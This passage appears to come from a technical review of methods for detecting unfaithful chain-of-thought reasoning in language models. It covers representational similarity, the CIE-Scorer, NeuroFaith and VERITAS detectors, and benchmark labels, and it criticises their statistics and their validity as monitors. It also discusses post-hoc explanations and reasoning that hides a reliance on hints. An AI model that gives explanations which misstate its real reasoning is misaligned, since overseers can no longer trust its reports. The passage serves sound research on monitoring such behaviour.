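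NLDD is better evidence than RSA of whether the answer depends on the chain, because it measures the effect of a change. But its values are ambiguous too, because the chain is cut short. As Ye and colleagues acknowledge, a low value at some step could mean that the step didn't matter, or that earlier steps were already enough. A high value could come from the error or from losing the later steps. Comparing the result with the intact chain cut at the same place would isolate the effect of the error.

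Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, give a clearer example of similar geometry without much causal effect. They studied models that reason in a series of internal vectors instead of written text, and compared these vectors with the activations for equivalent written steps. They report high CKA between the two, without a baseline, and call the vectors faithful encodings of the reasoning. But removing all the vectors changed just 10.7% of answers. Replacing them with the vectors from another problem changed 2.5%, while replacing a written chain with another problem's chain changed 95%. Targeted edits to an early vector changed up to 24.1% of answers, so the vectors can influence the output, but the models seem to depend on them far less than on written reasoning.

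### The same problem in a different order

Activations can also differ when the correct answer stays the same. In *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, Tao (2026) gave models lists of rules such as F(3) = 7 and G(7) = −2 and asked for the result of applying F then G to 3. Each list also contained irrelevant rules, such as F(5) = 9. Tao presented each of 100 problems in the same 50 orders, which changed the position of every rule but not the answer.

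Let $h_{t,p}$ be a model's average activation over the prompt for problem $t$ in order $p$. Let $\mu_p$ be the average over all $T$ problems in that order, and $\mu$ the average over all $P$ orders. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, Tao's measure is

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\frac{1}{P}\sum_p \lVert \mu_p-\mu\rVert^2}{\frac{1}{PT}\sum_{p,t}\lVert h_{t,p}-\mu_p\rVert^2}$$

It is high when the orders are far apart relative to the differences between problems in the same order. The prompt contains the same words in every order, so differences in vocabulary can't raise it.

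Across 16 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Tao found that more accurate models distinguished the orders more clearly, though one might expect them to ignore the order. The rank correlation between accuracy and SNR was 0.86 for two-step problems with four irrelevant chains of rules, 0.73 for two-step problems with seven, and 0.62 for three-step problems with four. After controlling for model size, these fell to 0.82, 0.65 and 0.47, and the last was no longer significant. Seven of the models are variants of Qwen2.5, so the 16 are not independent cases. The fixed answer in Tao's title is the correct answer, and the models may have given different answers for different orders, since accuracy is averaged over all of them.

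*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) suggests one reason why a good model might represent order. It used prompts that list two pairs of items and then repeat the first item of one pair, so the model has to supply the second. Each prompt had two versions, with the same tokens but the pairs in opposite order. RSA showed that the attention heads involved in the first stage of the lookup grouped prompts by whether the relevant pair came first or second, rather than by which item was repeated. A model that finds an answer by its position in the list has to keep track of the order. Tao did not test whether the models worked this way, and notes that SNR may reflect superficial differences in position.

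An explanation may list the premises in a different order from the question and still describe the reasoning accurately. If order does help models reason, a discrepancy score that compares activations could penalise that explanation more heavily in a model that reasons well.

Usama and Chang's models had similar activations even on problems that they answered differently, whereas the more accurate models in Tao's study had more distinct activations for different versions of the same problem. In Ye and colleagues' experiment, RSA followed the task more closely than the effect of the reasoning on the answer. In all three studies, the prompt's content seems to have shaped the geometry of the activations more than how the model reached its answer.

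The geometry of the models' activations may still reflect more than vocabulary or topic. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) compared 16 models on ordinary sentences from the web. The models' RSA was about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences but only about 0.10 among the closest ones. Distances between close sentences vary little, so noise may explain part of this drop, but the models clearly agreed more about broad distinctions than fine ones.

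Wu and Khosla then changed one property of the sentences at a time while keeping most of the words. They correlated one model's distances between the original sentences with another model's distances between original and altered sentences. Changing the logical scope, as when "every child read some book" becomes "some child read every book" (an invented example), lowered this correlation more than changing the syntax, the roles in an event or the discourse structure. The agreement between models therefore depends partly on logical form, which matters for reasoning. A single similarity score on a fixed set of problems can't show this, because the logic isn't varied separately from the words.

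## How do current detectors measure the gap between stated and internal reasoning?

The geometry studies discussed earlier average over many problems, but someone reading a chain of thought usually wants to know whether that particular chain is faithful. In May 2026, Shen and colleagues released CIE-Scorer, a detector built for this purpose. It takes a question and a chain of thought, gives the chain a discrepancy score, and classifies it as unfaithful if the score exceeds a threshold. They studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

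### How CIE-Scorer calculates a score

Tracing a circuit for every token takes a lot of memory, so CIE-Scorer starts by choosing a few tokens in each sentence. It first discards the tokens with the lowest entropy,

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the probability that the model gave to token $j$ of its vocabulary at that position. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token and rises as it spreads the probability over more options.

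CIE-Scorer then estimates how necessary each remaining token is. It replaces the token with another one, lets the model rewrite the rest of the sentence, and measures two effects. The first, $D_{\text{sent}}$, is the change in the sentence's meaning according to a separate text encoder. The second, $D_{\text{traj}}$, is the change in the model's predictions about what comes next. Necessity is a weighted average of the two:

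$$N = \lambda D_{\text{sent}} + (1-\lambda) D_{\text{traj}}$$

After rescaling necessity and entropy to run from 0 to 1 among the sentence's candidate tokens, CIE-Scorer ranks the tokens by

$$I = N(1 + \beta H)$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, the value used for all four datasets, entropy can raise a token's importance by at most half. A token with a necessity of 0.6 and the highest entropy scores 0.9 and ranks above a token with a necessity of 0.8 and the lowest entropy. CIE-Scorer keeps the few highest-scoring tokens that don't duplicate one another.

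CIE-Scorer next traces a circuit for each sentence. The tracing method replaces part of every layer with a transcoder, a substitute network whose many features are mostly inactive at any moment. Active features become the nodes of a graph, and each edge shows how much one feature contributed to another or to the predicted token. CIE-Scorer traces backwards from the last chosen token and includes only features at the chosen tokens. A graph neural network, which updates each node using its neighbours, then compresses the circuit into a vector of 256 numbers (128 for one dataset), which represents the internal reasoning in the comparison.

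On the external side, a small network called an adaptor converts the average layer 15 activations for each sentence into vectors of the same length as the internal ones.

Each side now has one vector $x_i$ per sentence, and CIE-Scorer turns both sides into graphs by the same rule. The edge from sentence $i$ to a later sentence $j$ has weight

$$A_{ij} = \mathbb{1}[j=i+1] + \eta\,\max\big(0,\cos(x_i,x_j)\big)$$

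The first term links each sentence to the next. The second links sentences that have similar vectors, and $\eta$ controls its strength. CIE-Scorer then rescales the edges that leave each sentence and computes the FGW distance between the two graphs. This distance is the discrepancy score $s$.

The graph network and the adaptor learn from chains that human annotators have labelled. If $y$ is 0 for a faithful chain and 1 for an unfaithful one, training minimises the average of

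$$(1-y)\,s + y\,\max(0,\ m-s)$$

This pushes the scores of faithful chains towards zero and the scores of unfaithful chains above a margin $m$. A separate set of labelled chains determines the threshold.

### Accuracy and transfer

The labelled chains come from *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and cover logic (LogiQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), algebra (AQuA) and the biomedical questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE-Bio). CIE-Scorer's two results tables swap the figures for AQuA and HLE-Bio, so the table below gives ranges over the four datasets. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged chains that are unfaithful) with recall (the share of unfaithful chains that the detector flags).

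| Method | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 36–43% | 35–44 |
| Altering the chain, the options or the stopping point (five tests) | 35–72% | 14–67 |
| Tracking token probabilities (two tests) | 33–64% | 10–76 |
| Language model as judge | 53–74% | 59–70 |
| CRV, on two datasets | 63–68% | 63–67 |
| CIE-Scorer | 69–78% | 61–80 |

CRV also uses circuits, but *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* introduced it to find reasoning errors, and Shen and colleagues adapted it to detect unfaithfulness. CRV ran out of memory on LogiQA and HLE-Bio. CIE-Scorer cut peak memory use by about half by tracing only selected tokens.

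CIE-Scorer's lead over the other methods is less secure than it looks in the table. The judge in this comparison has the same scores as a judge in *FaithCoT-Bench* that looks for errors in each step. Shen and colleagues left out another judge tested in *FaithCoT-Bench*, which assesses the faithfulness of the whole chain. That judge was right 73.6% of the time on LogiQA, compared with 69% for CIE-Scorer, and 82.0% of the time on AQuA, compared with 77% or 78%. One of the simpler tests, which inserts a mistake into the chain and checks whether the answer changes, has an accuracy of 71.6% on AQuA in the CIE-Scorer paper but 81.6% in *FaithCoT-Bench*, which would also put it ahead of CIE-Scorer.

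Accuracy on AQuA is a weak test in any case, because only 22% of Llama's AQuA chains are unfaithful. A detector that labeled every chain faithful would be right 78% of the time. F1 should expose such a detector, but the F1 figures are hard to interpret. With 22% unfaithful chains and 78% accuracy, F1 for detecting unfaithfulness can't exceed 67, even if the detector flags every unfaithful chain. CIE-Scorer's reported F1 on AQuA is about 73 or 80, depending on the table. Either its test set had a different mix of chains or Shen and colleagues calculated F1 differently.

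The size of CIE-Scorer's test sets isn't reported. *FaithCoT-Bench* has at most 100 questions per dataset from these sources, and fewer for HLE-Bio, and CIE-Scorer needs some of the chains for training. Even with 100 test chains, an accuracy of 77% would have a margin of error of about eight points, enough to cover most of the differences between CIE-Scorer and the better judge, whichever is ahead. According to *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026), the detector and the benchmark come from the same group, so results on labels from another group would be valuable.

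Shen and colleagues removed parts of CIE-Scorer to see which ones mattered. These are the average losses across the four datasets, calculated from their table because the averages in their text don't match it:

| Change | Loss of accuracy (points) | Loss of F1 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Choose tokens by entropy only | 10.0 | 13.0 |
| Choose tokens by necessity only | 6.5 | 8.8 |
| No edges between consecutive sentences | 5.0 | 9.0 |
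| No edges between similar sentences | 5.3 | 6.8 |
| No graph network for the circuits | 10.0 | 9.6 |

Every part seems to help, though with test sets this small, a five-point loss could be partly due to chance. The experiments also lack the most informative comparison, a classifier trained on the external vectors alone.

To test transfer, Shen and colleagues trained the detector on one dataset, tested it on another, and divided the resulting F1 by the F1 of a detector trained on the second dataset. Training on TruthfulQA gave a ratio of 0.905 on LogiQA, and training on HLE-Bio gave 1.036 on LogiQA and 0.825 on TruthfulQA. Most ratios involving AQuA, as either the training or the test set, were below 0.5. They attribute this to the difference between mathematics and the other domains. But a low score should mean the same in algebra as in biology if it simply means that the stated and internal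 reasoning match. The poor transfer suggests that the detector partly learns what unfaithful chains look like in a particular dataset.

### What the two graphs have in common

The two sides that CIE-Scorer compares come from the same model processing the same sentences, so they can agree about a sentence's topic even if the sentence had nothing to do with the answer. *Why2Speak* gives some evidence of how large this effect could be. It studied models that choose whether to act and state which type of intervention a situation calls for. At the end of the chain of thought, the models' activations matched the stated type better than the correct type, but this match was largely absent before the reasoning began. The models seem to have constructed the reason as they wrote, so measuring agreement after each sentence would have overstated how much the stated reason reflected the models' internal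 reasoning.

Another problem is that each circuit traces the prediction at a token within a sentence, not the prediction of the final answer. Suppose a model recognises a familiar problem, reaches 30 cm immediately, and then writes a valid derivation that it doesn't need. Each sentence of the derivation still has a circuit that produced it and may match it well, but none of these circuits shows how the model reached 30 cm.

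Each circuit covers only the chosen tokens of one sentence, which further limits what it can show. In the sentence "The hypotenuse is 13 cm", CIE-Scorer might choose "hypotenuse" and "13". The circuit then excludes features at the positions of the side lengths 5 and 12, which are in the question. It can include information that attention has already carried from the question into this sentence, but it can't show where that information came from or whether a later step used the 13.

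### What the edges measure

The edges between consecutive sentences are the same in both graphs by construction, and the rest come from the similarity of the sentence vectors. Shen and colleagues interpret the edges as dependencies between reasoning steps, and say that FGW compares the displayed dependencies with the internal flow of information, but no edge in either graph comes from tracing information between sentences.

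Without the similarity edges, the structural part of the distance can always be zero. Both graphs then have $A_{i,i+1}=1$ and zeros everywhere else. If the chain has $T$ sentences and we match each one to itself with weight $1/T$, the structural cost is

$$\frac{1}{T^2}\sum_{i,j}\big(A^{\text{int}}_{ij}-A^{\text{ext}}_{ij}\big)^2 = 0$$

This is true whatever the sentences say and whatever the model computed. FGW might choose another matching with a positive structural cost, but only to reduce the cost of the mismatch between vectors. The whole score can therefore be no higher than

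$$\frac{1-\alpha}{T}\sum_i \lVert x^{\text{int}}_i - x^{\text{ext}}_i\rVert^2$$

which is just the average distance between the two vectors for each sentence, multiplied by a constant. This version of CIE-Scorer still had an average accuracy of about 70%, against 75.5% for the full version. Most of its performance therefore doesn't require a difference in structure between the stated and internal reasoning.

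Adding the similarity edges makes the graphs differ, but only slightly. If all eight sentences in a chain have identical vectors on one side and mutually perpendicular vectors on the other, the two patterns of similarity are about as different as they can be. Yet with $\eta = 0.5$ and each sentence matched to itself, the structural cost is only 0.033, largely because both graphs have the same links between consecutive sentences.

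Letting FGW choose the matching is also of doubtful use here. When Bertram and colleagues compared neurons in different networks, no one knew which neuron corresponded to which, so a method that finds its own matching was useful. But in CIE-Scorer, sentence 3 on one side corresponds to sentence 3 on the other, so letting FGW choose can only lower the score and may hide a mismatch. Shen and colleagues show one faithful chain whose sentences mostly match themselves and one unfaithful chain whose matches are more scattered. The matching might be a useful signal, but two examples can't establish that.

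### Two kinds of unfaithfulness

The benchmark distinguishes two kinds of unfaithful chain. In post-hoc reasoning, the steps justify an answer that the model had already chosen. In a spurious reasoning chain, the steps look coherent but have no real causal connection to the question or the answer, for instance because the chain skips an essential step. Shen and colleagues split the discrepancy score into a feature component, which compares the sentence vectors, and a structure component, which compares the edges. They then correlated each component with each kind of unfaithfulness:

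| Kind of unfaithfulness | Correlation with feature component | Correlation with structure component |
|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc reasoning | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Spurious reasoning chain | 0.24 | 0.61 |

This is more informative than the finding that faithful chains have the lowest overall scores, because the detector is trained to give faithful chains low scores but not to distinguish the two kinds of unfaithful ones. Shen and colleagues conclude that post-hoc steps lack internal support, while spurious chains break the dependencies between steps. The text alone could also explain the result for spurious chains. Because the edges measure similarity, they will show an unusual pattern when a chain skips steps or reverses its conclusion.

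The component sizes are harder to interpret. For spurious chains on AQuA, the structure component averages 0.35 and the feature component 0.14. Because the edges leaving each sentence are rescaled to total 1, the structural cost for a chain of $T$ sentences can't exceed $2(T-1)/T^2$, which is 0.32 for five sentences and 0.22 for eight. Unless these chains were very short, the reported values must be on some other scale. The printed formulas for the components also omit the matching weights, without which even two identical graphs would have a positive structural cost.

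### A distance learned from labels

Unlike CKA and RSA, CIE-Scorer uses training to determine what counts as a small distance, so *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* describes it as a supervised detector. Training can produce a good detector that doesn't compare stated and internal reasoning at all.

In an extreme case, the graph network could give every circuit the same vector $c$. The adaptor could then learn to map activations to $c$ if their chain is labelled faithful, and far from $c$ otherwise. The score would be low for faithful chains and high for unfaithful ones, as the training objective requires, but it would not depend on the circuits. CIE-Scorer would in effect be a classifier of layer 15 activations. Alternatively, the adaptor could produce a constant and the graph network could classify the circuits.

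There is no evidence that training went to either extreme, and the ten-point drop without the graph network suggests that the encoded circuits contribute something. But training could have reached any solution in between, including one in which the score depends mainly on signs of unfaithfulness in the text. A low score shows that a chain resembles those that annotators called faithful, in whatever respects the two networks learned to use, but it does not directly measure the distance between an explanation and a computation.

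Two other detectors avoid some of these problems by comparing different things:

| Method | Stated side | Internal side | Use of faithfulness labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIE-Scorer | Average activations for each sentence | Encoded circuit for each sentence | To train the distance |
| NeuroFaith, two-step questions | Intermediate name in the explanation | Names decoded from activations on the question | None |
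| NeuroFaith, classification | Concepts in the explanation | Effect of erasing each concept | None |
| VERITAS, trajectory comparison | Word frequencies in each phase of the chain | Activations in each phase | To choose the direction of comparison |
| VERITAS, detector | None | Activations in each phase | To select words and train a classifier |

### NeuroFaith

NeuroFaith, by Bhan and colleagues, tests explanations that a model writes after its answer. For the two-step questions, such as the one about the home country of the director of *Persona*, a second language model extracts the intermediate name from the explanation. Bhan and colleagues then look for that name in the first model's activations using a technique called Patchscopes. They take the activation at the last token of "Persona" and insert it into a new prompt, "What is the following?", where the thing to be identified would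 go. If the model replies "Ingmar Bergman", the name counts as present. They repeat this for seven layers, with two insertion points each, and count the explanation as faithful if any attempt produces a match.

The test takes the activation from the question, before the model has written anything, so a match can't result from copying the explanation. This is a clear advantage over CIE-Scorer. The test also needs no faithfulness labels, and its result has a definite meaning.

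The figures below are for questions that the models answered correctly, apart from the last column.

| Model | Explanation gives the right name | Right name decoded | Explanation faithful | Explanation faithful, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 58.0% | 48.3% | 48.4% | 57.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 74.0% | 58.5% | 60.8% | 55.0% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 77.8% | 64.9% | 68.8% | 60.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 70.2% | 52.9% | 51.1% | 32.6% |

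Even when the models answered correctly, Bhan and colleagues could decode the correct intermediate name only 48% to 65% of the time. They suggest that the models sometimes took a shortcut, such as a direct association between *Persona* and Sweden. If so, an explanation that mentions Bergman is unfaithful. But the scores alone can't distinguish these shortcuts from cases where Patchscopes missed a name that the model did use, which would mean the explanation was faithful and the test was wrong.

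A match is also ambiguous, since a model may recall Bergman and still get to Sweden by the shortcut. Having many chances to find a match seems to be a smaller problem, since using one activation instead of the full set changed the scores by only about 10%.

For classification, Bhan and colleagues use an intervention. They had models sort news articles by topic (AGNews) and legal clauses by type (Ledgar), then explain each choice. To represent a concept such as "financial markets", they average the activations for texts that contain it and subtract the average for texts that don't. They then remove increasing amounts of the resulting vector $\vec c$ from the model's activations,

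$$h \leftarrow h - \lambda\,\vec c, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

and fit a line to the probability of the model's original choice as $\lambda$ increases. The faithfulness score is the share of concepts in the explanation whose removal has a significant effect in the right direction. The paper counts positive slopes, but removing a concept that supports the choice should produce a negative one, so the sign in the formula is presumably a slip.

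For correct classifications, scores ranged from 54.6% to 96.0% on the news articles and from 53.0% to 94.8% on the legal clauses. Scores did not rise steadily with model size. Gemma-2-9B scored 96.0% on the news articles, while the 27-billion-parameter version scored 74.0%. This test changes the activations and observes the output, so it provides better evidence of causal use than decoding a name does.

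Neither version of NeuroFaith penalises omissions, because the score only measures how many of the concepts named in an explanation matter. Suppose a model classifies an article as business news mainly because of the newspaper's name, and slightly because of a reference to share prices. An explanation that mentions only share prices would get a perfect score. This is a serious limitation for detecting hidden hints and biases, where the worry is what the explanation leaves out.

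Bhan and colleagues also looked for a direction in the models' activations that separates high-scoring explanations from low-scoring ones. Simple classifiers based on such directions reached F1 scores of 61% to 75%. Pushing activations along this direction made about 9% to 11% of unfaithful explanations of two-step answers faithful, as judged by NeuroFaith itself. But the direction varied with the task. In Gemma-2-27B, the cosine similarity was as high as 0.49 between the directions for news articles and legal clauses, and as low as −0.37 between those for legal clauses and two-step questions. This variation, like the poor transfer of CIE-Scorer to algebra, is a reason to doubt that models have a single internal signature of faithfulness.

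### Trajectories through a reasoning trace

VERITAS, which Wang and colleagues released in October 2026, follows a chain of thought from beginning to end. It divides the chain into five phases of equal length and averages the activations at sentence and clause boundaries in each phase, separately for each layer. To make layers comparable, it uses a technique called the Jacobian lens. For layer $\ell$, the lens is the matrix

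$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\sum_{t'\ge t}\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\Big]$$

where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $L$ is the last layer. It estimates how a small change at layer $\ell$ affects the final layer, both at that token and at later ones. Multiplying by the matrix that converts final activations into token scores gives a direction for every word in the vocabulary. An activation that points in a word's direction makes the model more likely to write that word, now or later.

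Wang and colleagues use these word directions to plot each phase's activations and word counts along a line from unfaithful to faithful internal states. These curves moved more alike for faithful chains on TruthfulQA. This method comes closer than CIE-Scorer to comparing words with activations, but Wang and colleagues compare the curves by eye and don't calculate a discrepancy for individual chains. Word counts also ignore order and logic, so "A causes B" and "B causes A" have identical counts.

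The detector itself uses only the model's internal activations, not the visible text of its reasoning. Wang and colleagues pair faithful and unfaithful chains for the same question, subtract their average activations, and find words whose directions match the difference. For a new chain, the detector measures how strongly the activations align with these words in each layer and phase, which words they align with overall, and whether the alignment changes in a consistent direction. A linear classifier then uses these measurements, up to 554 numbers per chain, to predict whether the chain is faithful.

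Wang and colleagues tested the detector on *FaithCoT-Bench* and on BonaFide, a set of 1,016 chains that followed a misleading hint. A BonaFide chain counts as faithful if it acknowledges relying on the hint. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on faithful chains and the accuracy on unfaithful ones, so guessing scores 0.5 even when the classes are uneven. The probes are classifiers trained on ordinary activations from a single layer, and each figure is for the better of two versions.

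| Dataset | VERITAS, Qwen3-4B | Probe, Qwen3-4B | VERITAS, Llama-3.1-8B | Probe, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BonaFide | 0.852 | 0.819 | 0.884 | 0.789 |
| AQuA | 0.765 | 0.730 | 0.720 | 0.677 |
| LogiQA | 0.719 | 0.561 | 0.688 | 0.622 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.768 | 0.726 | 0.773 | 0.709 |
| HLE-Bio | 0.641 | 0.545 | 0.621 | 0.558 |

VERITAS averaged 0.749 with Qwen3 and 0.737 with Llama. It beat the probes in every comparison, but some of its lead may come from Wang and colleagues reporting the combination of features with the highest balanced accuracy, while the probes used a layer fixed in advance. The probes often predicted the labels better than chance from a single layer's activations, so CIE-Scorer's trained distance could succeed without using the circuits.

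The words that VERITAS selects are supposed to explain its decisions. On BonaFide, faithful chains aligned more strongly with "text", "provided", "statement" and "assess". Wang and colleagues interpret these words as signs of reasoning grounded in the question. But a chain that acknowledges a hint has to mention the material containing that hint, so the activations may only reflect what the chain says.

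When Wang and colleagues applied a detector trained on one *FaithCoT-Bench* dataset to another, it kept 88% to 90% of its balanced accuracy. These percentages overstate how well the detector transfers, because random guessing, which scores 0.5, would keep about 69%. A fall from 0.72 to 0.64 loses more than a third of the advantage over guessing.

The main difficulty is that the activations usually come from a model that didn't write the chain. Wang and colleagues feed finished chains to Qwen3 or Llama and record the activations as the model reads them. The *FaithCoT-Bench* chains came from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so Qwen3 wrote none of them. Its activations depend only on the question, the text of the chain and its own training, so they contain no information about computation inside GPT-4o-mini that left no trace in the text. Yet VERITAS did slightly better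 on these four datasets with Qwen3 (0.72 on average) than with Llama (0.70), which wrote some of the chains. This suggests that the detector mostly detects signs of unfaithfulness in the text. Wang and colleagues could test this by comparing Llama's results on its own chains with its results on the other three models' chains.

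## Do these scores agree with interventions and other tests of faithfulness?

CIE-Scorer agreed with human labels on 69% to 78% of chains. That figure measures how well the scorer detects unfaithful reasoning only if the labels separate faithful chains from unfaithful ones. Researchers can also check a score by comparing it with other faithfulness metrics, or by changing something inside the model to see whether the answer changes.

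### What the annotators could see

The labels come from *FaithCoT-Bench*. Shen and colleagues had two experts in language-model reasoning read each question, chain of thought and final answer. The annotators worked from the text alone, without examining activations or rerunning the model on altered questions.

The annotators worked in three rounds. In the first, each annotator independently marked every chain as faithful, unfaithful or uncertain, recorded a confidence level, and identified the steps responsible for any unfaithfulness. In the second, they discussed their disagreements and low-confidence cases, and listed eight warning signs. In the third, they rechecked each other's labels against that list and discarded any case they still could not settle.

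Shen and colleagues measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement to expect by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of chains on which the annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random but at their usual rates. Kappa was high, ranging from 0.81 to 0.97 across the four datasets, but it measures agreement after the annotators had discussed their differences and dropped the cases they could not resolve. It is therefore weak evidence that two other people would independently choose the same labels.

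Even perfect agreement would be only about the text. The most common warning sign was a skipped step (24% of cases), followed by an explanation that focuses on the chosen option and neglects the others (20%). But a model can leave a step out of its written chain because it did two steps at once, in which case the chain is faithful. Conversely, an annotator would probably pass the earlier explanation about Rome and New York, because its unfaithfulness shows only when the cities are swapped.

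One of the benchmark's examples is hard to judge for the same reason. A model was asked what "coma" originally stood for. It traced the word to Greek and concluded that the word did not stand for anything. The annotators marked the chain as unfaithful because it reversed its earlier reasoning without explanation. But a Greek origin is a sensible reason to think "coma" is not an acronym, and the model may have reached its answer that way.

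Shen and colleagues acknowledge the problem, describing the visible signs as practical substitutes for a reasoning process that no one can observe directly. They leave it to future work to test whether the signs match what happens inside the model.

The annotators also marked chains as unfaithful more often when the answer was wrong. Across all datasets and models, they did so for 204 of 393 chains with wrong answers (52%) and 185 of 790 chains with right answers (23%). A detector that flagged every wrong answer and nothing else would have a balanced accuracy of 0.64, while VERITAS averaged 0.70 to 0.72 over the same four datasets. The comparison is rough, because the 0.64 pools datasets of different difficulty, but it suggests that a detector could achieve much of this accuracy by identifying chains that have gone wrong.

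Language model judges agreed best with the benchmark's labels, and methods based on token probabilities agreed worst. But the judges had an advantage whether or not the labels are right about the model's internals, because their prompt gave them the same kind of text that the annotators read and described the same two kinds of unfaithfulness. This weakens the ranking as evidence for Shen and colleagues' conclusion that token probabilities are not enough to detect unfaithfulness.

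### Metrics that disagree about the same explanations

Metrics that all measure faithfulness should mostly agree. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) compared two metrics on explanations that four models wrote for their own answers across six datasets.

The first metric averages three tests. In one, the model writes questions based on the explanation and tries to answer them from it. In another, the model rewrites the explanation to support a different answer, then reconsiders its own answer. In the third, the model picks out the important keywords and reports whether it could still answer without them. The second metric uses a single test, which slightly edits the explanation to support a different answer and gives the edited version to the model as context. If the model switches to that answer, the original explanation counts as faithful.

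The two metrics disagreed about whether an explanation was faithful 50.4% of the time, averaged over the 24 combinations of model and dataset, with a range of 35.8% to 67.2%. Two unrelated metrics would disagree half the time if either one classified half of the explanations as faithful.

Some of this disagreement comes from the cutoffs for counting an explanation as faithful. The first metric produces a score between 0 and 1, and Dhaini and colleagues counted the top quarter of scores in each dataset as faithful. On the mathematics dataset GSM8K, however, at least 477 of 1,000 explanations passed, perhaps because many scores were tied at the threshold. Those 477 all failed the second metric, and only 40 explanations passed the second but failed the first. Because the pass rates were so different, the metrics would have disagreed on at least 437 explanations even if they had ranked all 1,000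 in the same order. A rank correlation between the underlying scores would better measure whether the metrics detect the same thing, but the second metric has no scale finer than pass or fail.

Dhaini and colleagues reasonably advise against treating any single metric as the truth. But their result covers only one pair of metrics, neither of which uses activations, and it can't show which metric is wrong when the two disagree.

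### Building cases with a known answer

Finding out which metrics are wrong requires explanations whose faithfulness is known in advance. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, created such cases by editing the facts stored in models.

Suppose one copy of a model believes that Rihanna is a researcher and another believes that she is a lawyer. Both answer "No" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. "Rihanna is a researcher" is a faithful explanation of the first copy's answer but not of the second's. That explanation and "Rihanna is a lawyer" are both false and support the same answer, so a metric can't distinguish them by checking facts or comparing conclusions.

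Zaman and Srivastava score a metric $F$ by how often it prefers the faithful explanation $u_i$ to the unfaithful one $v_i$:

$$D(F) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[F(u_i) > F(v_i)\big]$$

They call this diagnosticity. A metric that assigned scores at random would get 0.5. The four tasks were checking facts, completing analogies, counting objects of a given type, and answering questions that need several facts. In most experiments they edited the models by putting the false belief in the prompt, and wrote the explanations themselves so that each one mentioned the edited belief.

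The table shows results for metrics that apply to chains of thought. Each cell gives the score for Qwen2.5-7B and then for Gemma-2-9B.

| Metric | Fact-checking | Analogy | Counting | Several facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the explanation short | 0.752, 0.416 | 0.501, 0.300 | 0.468, 0.286 | 0.490, 0.465 |
| Replace it with dots | 0.824, 0.280 | 0.554, 0.551 | 0.432, 0.266 | 0.515, 0.470 |
| Insert a mistake | 0.493, 0.405 | 0.580, 0.599 | 0.579, 0.417 | 0.440, 0.550 |
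| Paraphrase it | 0.561, 0.563 | 0.561, 0.509 | 0.609, 0.581 | 0.510, 0.535 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.559, 0.598 | 0.318, 0.939 | 0.539, 0.506 | 0.490, 0.540 |

On fact-checking, replacing the explanation with dots gave the best result for Qwen and one of the worst for Gemma. Paraphrasing was the most consistent, scoring above 0.5 in all eight cases, five of them significantly, but never above 0.61. No metric was significantly better than chance on questions that need several facts, which are closest to the reasoning people want to monitor.

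Of the metrics compared here, CC-SHAP is the most similar to a discrepancy score. It estimates how much each input word contributed to the answer and to the explanation, and measures how similar the two sets of contributions are. Its scores of 0.318 and 0.939, both on the analogy task, are less alarming than they look because that task is the least reliable of the four. Zaman and Srivastava checked their edits by testing whether an edited model assigned a higher probability to its own explanation than to the other copy's. For analogies it did so less than half the time, so the "faithful" explanations may not have been faithful.

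Two other metrics, which apply to explanations written after the answer, scored close to zero because they usually gave both explanations the same score, and the formula counts a tie as a failure. Their low scores therefore don't mean that they systematically rated unfaithful explanations higher. Ties also lowered the dots test's score for Qwen on fact-checking from 0.824 to 0.008 when Zaman and Srivastava reduced the test to a yes-or-no verdict.

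The scores also depend on the editing method. When Zaman and Srivastava changed Qwen's weights instead of its prompt, every chain-of-thought metric in the table fell below 0.5 on fact-checking, with the dots test dropping to 0.459. They report that results from the two methods were strongly correlated (0.91 for fact-checking), but that correlation is across metrics, and the two metrics that scored near zero under both methods would produce a high correlation almost by themselves.

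The same design would be a good test of a discrepancy score, provided the false belief is edited into the weights. If the belief were in the prompt instead, the word "researcher" would appear in both the prompt and the faithful explanation. That explanation could then score better simply because the model's activations already contained the word.

### From shared concepts to a causal test

*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* measures similarity and causal effect on the same activations, so it can show directly whether one predicts the other. Wang and colleagues studied five models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters on four question sets. Each model answered with and without its own chain of thought in the input.

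Wang and colleagues took the activation $r$ at the answer position in each run and passed it through a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of many learned features, only a few of which are active at a time:

$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,r + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat r = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The vector $a$ lists how active each feature is, and $\hat r$ is the reconstructed activation. Wang and colleagues call the features concepts. Both runs go through the same autoencoder, so concept 4,649 is the same concept in both. Depending on the model and dataset, an average of 33% to 75% of the concepts active in the direct run were also active in the run with a chain.

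To test whether these shared concepts matter, they subtracted all of them from the activation in the direct run. If $m$ is 1 for shared concepts and 0 for the rest, then

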